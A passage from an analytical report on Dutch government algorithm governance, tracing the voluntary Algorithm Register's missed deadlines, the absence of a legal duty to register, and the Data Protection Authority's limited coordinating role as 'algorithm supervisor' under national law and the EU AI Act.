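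The comparison has other weaknesses. The 86 came from the ministries' own incomplete lists, which were more than two years old and included algorithms that posed little risk, while the motion covered only high-risk algorithms. The two figures do not show how many of the 86 were high-risk, or whether the 28 came from the same lists. They were good evidence that the register was far from complete, but they could not show how much was missing.

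Van Huffelen advised against motion 992 because she first had to decide what belonged in the register, preferred to rely on voluntary cooperation for the time being, and saw no point in legislating ahead of the European rules. Van Baarle replied that he was fed up with handbooks and referrals. The debate closed without a vote, and the duty the motion called for was not introduced. In 2025, when the Interior Ministry listed the House's motions on filling the register, it named two others but not 992.

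### How the deadlines moved

In the February debate, Dekker-Abdulaziz asked Van Huffelen whether she had a deadline in mind for her fellow ministers. Van Huffelen answered that the register should be full by the end of 2023, the one firm date she gave in the debate. When Rahimi welcomed this, Van Huffelen added that she meant only central government, because she could not decide for municipalities. She thought she had already put the date in a letter, but it was not in the launch letter. It was also not in the list of undertakings that the chair read out at the end of the debate.

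That list did include a promise to inform the House before the summer about a possible duty to register. To introduce such a duty quickly, Marieke Koekkoek of Volt had suggested that Parliament pass a short provision establishing it and that the government settle the details by decree once the EU AI Act was final. Van Huffelen pointed instead to a planned amendment of the General Administrative Law Act, which would reveal the algorithms behind government decisions. But when the chair read out the bill's early arrival as an undertaking, Van Huffelen had it removed because she was not responsible for the bill.

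The deadline for central government lasted less than five months. On 7 July 2023 the cabinet promised that the register would be up to date in 2025 and include at least the high-risk algorithms, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2024). By December 2024, the date of that letter, the cabinet was reporting progress to the House in its annual report on government operations.

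Members of the House continued to press the government. During the House's review of the Justice Ministry's annual report for 2022, Dekker-Abdulaziz introduced one of the two motions that the Interior Ministry listed in 2025. The Court publishes its yearly audit of each ministry for the same review, so members had access to its findings. This does not establish that an audit prompted the motion, and the Interior Ministry did not suggest a connection.

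In October 2024, almost two years after Visser left, the Court published a survey of artificial intelligence in central government. It counted 433 AI systems, of which about 5 per cent, or some 20, were in the register. The survey is not comparable with the earlier list of 86, which consisted mostly of simple algorithms. Many of those would not count as AI, though the register is open to both kinds. The government had also never promised to register all 433 systems, because not every AI system carries a high risk. Even so, 5 per cent was a poor result for a register that was supposed to have been complete for central government ten months earlier.

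The House returned to the subject on 20 February 2025, when a motion by Jesse Six Dijkstra of the party New Social Contract asked each ministry for a progress letter. *Brief van de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (Ministerie van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport, 2025), the health ministry's reply, explains that the motion used two categories from the register's official guide. Category A is high-risk AI, and category B is other algorithms with a significant impact. This made it harder for a ministry to present a rising number of entries as progress if the most important algorithms were missing.

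Michiel van Nispen of the Socialist Party submitted the other motion on the Interior Ministry's list. In response to his motion and Dekker-Abdulaziz's, the ministries promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. This was the same year they had promised in 2023, but the new promise covered less because it left out simple rule-based algorithms, which can also do serious harm. Some ministries had sent the House their own schedules for algorithms in category B.

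### Why there is still no legal duty

At the launch, Van Huffelen had written that she was preparing to make registration compulsory, in 2024 at the earliest. The cabinet first had to decide which algorithms the duty would cover and test whether public bodies could comply. She also wanted to wait for the final text of the EU AI Act, which was to require registration of high-risk AI systems in a public European database. She would then consider whether Dutch public bodies needed additional rules.

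In a debate on 28 January 2025, members asked the cabinet to explore whether the time had come for a legal duty. Van Marum answered on 9 September that it was "not (yet)" appropriate. By then the register contained 1,000 algorithms, up from 675 at the start of the year. (He dated its launch to early 2022, almost a year too soon.)

Van Marum gave several reasons. He wrote that the register itself, the Algorithm Framework and the human rights assessment had made public bodies more aware of the issue, and that the EU AI Act had clarified which uses count as risky. He expected new policy on algorithmic decisions and automated selection to make registration more urgent. Above all, he relied on the planned auditable version of the Algorithm Framework.

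These are reasons to expect more entries, but none of them requires a public body to make one. Neither the auditable version nor the new policy on algorithmic decisions existed yet. The number of entries had grown by almost half in eight months, but that figure covered all levels of government and does not show what was missing. Van Marum had only just asked the Central Government Audit Service (ADR) to examine the quality and completeness of the entries, so he decided against a duty to register before he knew how well the voluntary approach had worked.

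The case for a duty to register had changed little since 2023. Dekker-Abdulaziz wanted an obligation because voluntary registration had produced so few entries, and Koekkoek wanted one that someone could enforce. Slootweg had asked what supervisors could do if a public body failed to register, and without a duty they can do very little. The main argument against it was that a Dutch definition might conflict with the European one. That was a good reason to wait in 2023, but a much weaker one once the EU AI Act was in force, as Van Marum's own remark about its clarity suggests. A duty would still need rules for simple algorithms, which the Act does not cover.

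### The register in late 2026

Van Marum had promised the House a progress letter on the register by the end of 2025, and his department repeated the promise on 14 November. On 18 December he sent a collective letter on digital policy, whose last part covered data, AI and algorithms (Ministerie van BZK). The ADR's studies of the register and the Algorithm Framework were due to reach the House in the second quarter of 2026. It is not clear what the ADR concluded about the register's completeness, and there is no sign that the cabinet has since introduced a legal duty.

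A voluntary register can miss algorithms that are in use, as a case from December 2026 shows. The Benefits department, whose housing benefit algorithm had failed the 2022 audit, was using an unregistered algorithm to find parents who might have to repay a large amount of childcare benefit. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), a news agency report based on an article in *de Volkskrant*, says the department has used the algorithm since 2022 to offer parents a personal adviser, who helps them report changes in income or living arrangements on time. By June 2024, more than 1,800 parents had accepted, most of whom the department had found through the algorithm.

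The aim is to prevent debts, whereas the tax authority caused them in the benefits scandal. But in May 2025 the Court had warned that the department could use what parents told their advisers for other purposes, such as detecting fraud. Colleagues who investigated misuse could read the advisers' notes.

The ministries' promise for 2025 covered only high-risk AI, and it is unclear whether this algorithm qualifies, so the missing entry does not necessarily break that promise. Registration would have let parents find out how the department had selected them before they decided what to tell an adviser, though it would not have stopped investigators from reading the notes.

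## How the Data Protection Authority became the algorithm supervisor

A register entry does not establish that an algorithm follows the law, so supervisors have to check. Since January 2023 the Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, AP), the Dutch privacy regulator, has coordinated their work on algorithms. The cabinet called this role the "algorithm supervisor", although it came without new powers. The governing parties had promised the role in their coalition agreement, and there is little evidence that the Court of Audit influenced that promise.

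### From advice against a supervisor to a coalition promise

In 2019 the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners studied the supervision of government algorithms for the Interior Ministry. It found no legal gaps in the existing supervisors' powers, because public bodies use algorithms to carry out tasks that those supervisors already covered. It advised against a separate supervisor for the time being, but wanted the government to keep reviewing the matter. State secretary Van Huffelen summarised this advice in the design letter that the ministry sent to the House on 22 December 2022.

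The consultants also recommended that an outside party periodically audit algorithms, so the idea predated the Court's February 2020 announcement of its first audit. In June 2021, five months after the Court published that audit, the ministries' project group still saw no need for a new supervisor.

A House motion by Stephan van Baarle, of the party DENK, then called for algorithms to be checked for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness, and for existing supervisors to become stronger algorithm watchdogs. In response, the government promised in October 2021 to discuss improvements with the supervisors. Van Huffelen's letter cites the motion in parliamentary file 35 925 VII as number 33 in the text but number 3 in the footnotes. 33 is probably right, because the file concerns the Interior Ministry's budget for 2022, and the lowest numbers in a budget file normally go to the bill and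 its explanation.

The coalition agreement followed on 15 December 2021. The governing parties promised checks on the same three points and an algorithm supervisor to oversee them, and their budget annex assigned the money to the AP. The Court's audit of nine algorithms came out five months later, so it cannot have prompted the choice. The first audit could have contributed. Lourens Visser, the central government's chief information officer, named it as one of several reports behind the plan.

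### The reasons in the design letter

Van Huffelen began with harm that algorithms had already done, citing the childcare benefits scandal and recruitment algorithms that had in some cases led to exclusion and discrimination. She also cited Van Baarle's motion and reports by the Central Government Audit Service (ADR) and the Scientific Council for Government Policy, which advises the cabinet on long-term questions. The ADR had found that developers often worked without clear criteria and that agencies often had no checks afterwards. The Scientific Council expected legislation and supervision to become more important as AI spread through society.

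Not all of this can explain the original decision. The Scientific Council published its report in November 2021, a month before the coalition agreement, but the ADR's report dates from June 2022. The parties that made the plan could not have read the ADR's report, although Van Huffelen could later use it to defend the plan.

She cited neither of the Court's audits among her reasons, although the auditors had also found missing safeguards. She mentioned the Court only as a participant in an informal AI working group, where supervisors and other bodies had shared knowledge and cases since 2020.

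One footnote almost certainly gives the wrong reference for the ADR's report. It describes the report as an annex to document 854 in parliamentary file 26 643, the Court's letter presenting its 2022 audit, but the Court sent that letter on 18 May, three weeks before the date of the report. The footnote is therefore not evidence that the audit influenced the design.

The Court had more influence on the study attached to the letter, *Inrichting algoritmetoezicht* (Nas and Ouburg, 2022), which the ministry had commissioned from the consultancy Privacy Company. Nas and Ouburg took their definition of an algorithm from the Court's second audit and wrote that the ministry used it too. They also recommended the Court's audit framework for periodic audits of government algorithms. Van Huffelen agreed to explore periodic audits, but she suggested the ADR as a possible auditor and did not mention the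 Court's framework.

Nas and Ouburg went further and wrote that the ADR had made its own framework by refining the Court's. The ADR passage they quote supports this only weakly. It lists several other sources and adds that the ADR had coordinated its framework with those of "other parties", but it doesn't name the Court.

They called the decision to have a supervisor a direct result of the public outcry over the benefits scandal, which had led to many motions. They said one practical reason for choosing the AP was that placing the new role inside an existing body was quick.

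### Three tasks and a small budget

*Nota t.b.v. inrichting algoritmetoezichthouder* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2022), a cover note of 14 December from Van Huffelen's officials, set out the agreement with the AP. The AP would identify risks that cut across sectors, share what it learned, improve cooperation between supervisors, and work with them on a common explanation of the rules. It set up a new department for this, the algorithm coordination directorate (DCA).

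The directorate cannot overrule another supervisor. If a hospital uses an algorithm that processes patients' data, for example, both the health inspectorate and the AP may have the power to act, the AP because of the personal data. If they disagree, they have to settle it between themselves. Van Huffelen confirmed this in a letter that the Ministerie van BZK sent to the House on 24 May 2023, after members asked whether the AP had the final say.

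The ministry had considered more visible alternatives, including a public complaints desk and a new website with a database of cases. Most of the experts it consulted preferred coordination. They feared that another desk would confuse people who already had many to choose from, and doubted that a database would be worth the cost. Another drawback of a complaints desk, according to Nas and Ouburg, was that people usually do not know whether an algorithm caused their problem. They also warned that handling individual complaints under the GDPR had left the AP with large backlogs.

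The budget for coordination was €1 million in 2023, €2 million in 2024, €3 million in 2025 and €3.6 million a year from 2026. The consultants estimated that the first million would pay for about six and a half full-time staff. They counted at least 22 supervisors already dealing with algorithms and predicted that the new money would not visibly improve supervision in the first year.

The AP also received €2.61 million a year from 2023 to strengthen its supervision of algorithms under privacy law. This money came from a programme to improve public services, which Nas and Ouburg linked to the parliamentary inquiry into childcare benefits. The AP could already fine organisations that processed personal data unlawfully, whether or not they used an algorithm. In the first year, it therefore received more than twice as much extra money for its existing enforcement work as for its new role.

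The Interior Ministry commissioned the coordinating tasks, and the Justice Ministry oversaw the money. This is slightly awkward, because ministries use algorithms themselves. The consultants thought the Interior Ministry could set rules for this work without infringing the AP's independence, since the tasks went beyond privacy supervision.

### The dispute of February 2023

The Tweede Kamer's committee on digital affairs debated the design on 15 February 2023. Van Baarle welcomed the new role but called it a supervisor that does not supervise. He wanted inspectors to walk into an organisation and demand to see what was on its computers. Evert Jan Slootweg of the Christian Democrats thought the new body was perhaps closer to a centre of expertise. He accepted this as a first step and wanted to give the body more powers over time.

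Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party agreed with Slootweg's description but objected to settling on the AP so early. She said the House was still working out what it wanted from supervision and might conclude that the Court of Audit was a much more logical choice, because its auditors actually looked inside algorithms. Slootweg preferred to spend his energy on the supervisor's powers rather than on where to place it. Leijten replied that the House had heard this before, about the organisation that compensates victims of the benefits scandal. The House had given that organisation a chance because so much energy had gone into it, she said, and three years later members used the same argument against changing course.

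| Body | Whose algorithms it can examine | What it can do about them |
|---|---|---|
| Court of Audit | Those of central government | Investigate, publish and recommend |
| AP as privacy regulator | Those that process personal data, in government and business | Investigate, fine and issue binding orders |
| The AP's coordination directorate | None under powers of its own, though it analyses risks in all sectors | Share information, coordinate and advise |

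Leijten was right about the depth of the Court's work, but she exaggerated when she said the Court examined six algorithms a year and always found red flags. It had tested three algorithms in its first audit and nine in its second, an average of six, and three of the nine had passed.

The bigger problem with her proposal is that the Court cannot impose sanctions, so agencies could keep using the algorithms that failed its 2022 audit. Making the Court the supervisor would not have changed that unless parliament also gave it the power to issue fines or orders. The Court would also have needed a wider remit to cover municipalities and companies. It would have been simpler for the Court to keep investigating and for the AP to act on any breach of privacy law the Court found.

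Van Huffelen rejected the term "centre of expertise". She said that the AP could already investigate algorithms that process personal data and impose fines, and that it had fined the tax authority. This was correct, but the AP had those powers before 2023, so her answer did not address what the new role added. On that point, Slootweg's description was accurate. When Kathmann pressed her, Van Huffelen acknowledged that broader supervision of algorithms had no legal basis yet.

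She also assured Kathmann that supervisors could always look inside algorithms, even those that the police kept from the public, but this is true only when a supervisor acts within its legal powers. Nas and Ouburg had advised the ministry to consider giving the new algorithm supervisor the power to demand information, inspect records and require cooperation, because the supervisor lacked these powers for its wider task.

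Leijten understated what the AP could do. She said it could not take an algorithm out of use, but the GDPR allows a privacy regulator to ban unlawful processing of personal data, which can have that effect. She also said that data under the Police Data Act fell outside the AP's supervision. The GDPR does not apply to those data, but the consultants listed the police among the bodies the AP supervises. Her argument was strongest for algorithms that use no personal data. A system that uses only neighbourhood statistics can still disadvantage residents, and privacy law may give the AP no grounds to intervene.

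Slootweg also asked whether an agency had to go to the AP before using a new algorithm. Van Huffelen said it did not, and that the AP would probably not get that role. The AP could still act against an unlawful algorithm.

### Motion 988 and the government's answer

By the follow-up debate of 28 March, Leijten's proposal no longer included the Court. In motion 988, *Motie van het lid Leijten* (2023), Leijten asked the government to organise and equip the AP to supervise the operation, use and content of algorithms. She noted that the AP would have to function as a centre of expertise instead, and that Van Huffelen herself was managing expectations because of the limited budget. The last point came from the design letter, where Van Huffelen had reported it as advice from the expert sessions.

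The motion described the gap more precisely than the February debate had. But the AP would still have needed a change in the law to enforce rules on algorithms that did not use personal data.

The day before, Van Huffelen had met seven supervisors, including the AP and the regulators for competition, financial markets and the media. They agreed that AI and algorithms required coordination, but some warned against too many consultation bodies. The financial regulators and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI) said they already had plenty of experience with algorithms. The AP stressed that its new directorate would not take over anyone's powers. The supervisors' comments help explain why the government did not put one body in charge. Most of the experts consulted in 2022 had also thought a single supervisor for all algorithms was impossible, because judging a risk requires knowledge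 of the sector.

In her letter of 24 May, Van Huffelen kept the design unchanged. Rahimi had asked whether an auditor could check algorithms every year, as accountants check a municipality's books. She replied that the ADR already gave regular advice and that the Court could start investigations on its own initiative. Here she cited both of the Court's audits, but as evidence of an existing check on government, not as a reason to create the algorithm supervisor. By then the House had adopted Kathmann's motion on expert teams with confidential access to algorithms, and Van Huffelen hoped to report on it in the third quarter.

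### Supervision under the EU AI Act

Van Huffelen postponed the larger decisions until the EU AI Act was final. In the design letter she had listed tasks the AP might take on later, such as checking whether public bodies had carried out human rights assessments or filled in the Algorithm Register. Checking the register depended on a duty to register, which the government did not introduce.

The AP also wanted a role under the European rules. Nas and Ouburg quoted a March 2022 paper in which the AP argued that privacy regulators should play an important part, because many concerns about AI involve personal data. They also noted that the AI Act builds on product safety law, and that the AP's staff had no experience of supervising product safety. The RDI's predecessor, by contrast, already chaired a European working group on the supervision of AI.

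In May 2023 Van Huffelen expected the AI Act to take effect at the end of 2025 at the earliest. It entered into force in August 2024, although its duties apply in stages, and it gave member states until 2 August 2025 to appoint supervisors. In November 2024 the AP and the RDI advised the cabinet to divide the work among existing supervisors, with the two of them coordinating. The experts had recommended a similar arrangement in 2022.

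That advice gave the AP no powers. Dutch supervisors need national legislation before they can impose the Act's fines, and the 2021 coalition agreement dealt only with the coordinating role. The 2022 and 2023 decisions therefore do not determine what the AP may enforce under the Act in late 2026.

As part of its coordinating work, the AP has regularly issued public reports on algorithm risks since 2023. Van Huffelen had asked for one by the end of that year. The AP's coordination budget was due to reach its permanent level of €3.6 million in 2026, but this figure comes from the 2021 agreement and later cabinets could change it.

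Many of the simple algorithms that the Court audited will also fall outside the AI Act and under other laws. Where such an algorithm processes personal data, the AP can still use the privacy powers it had before it became the algorithm supervisor.
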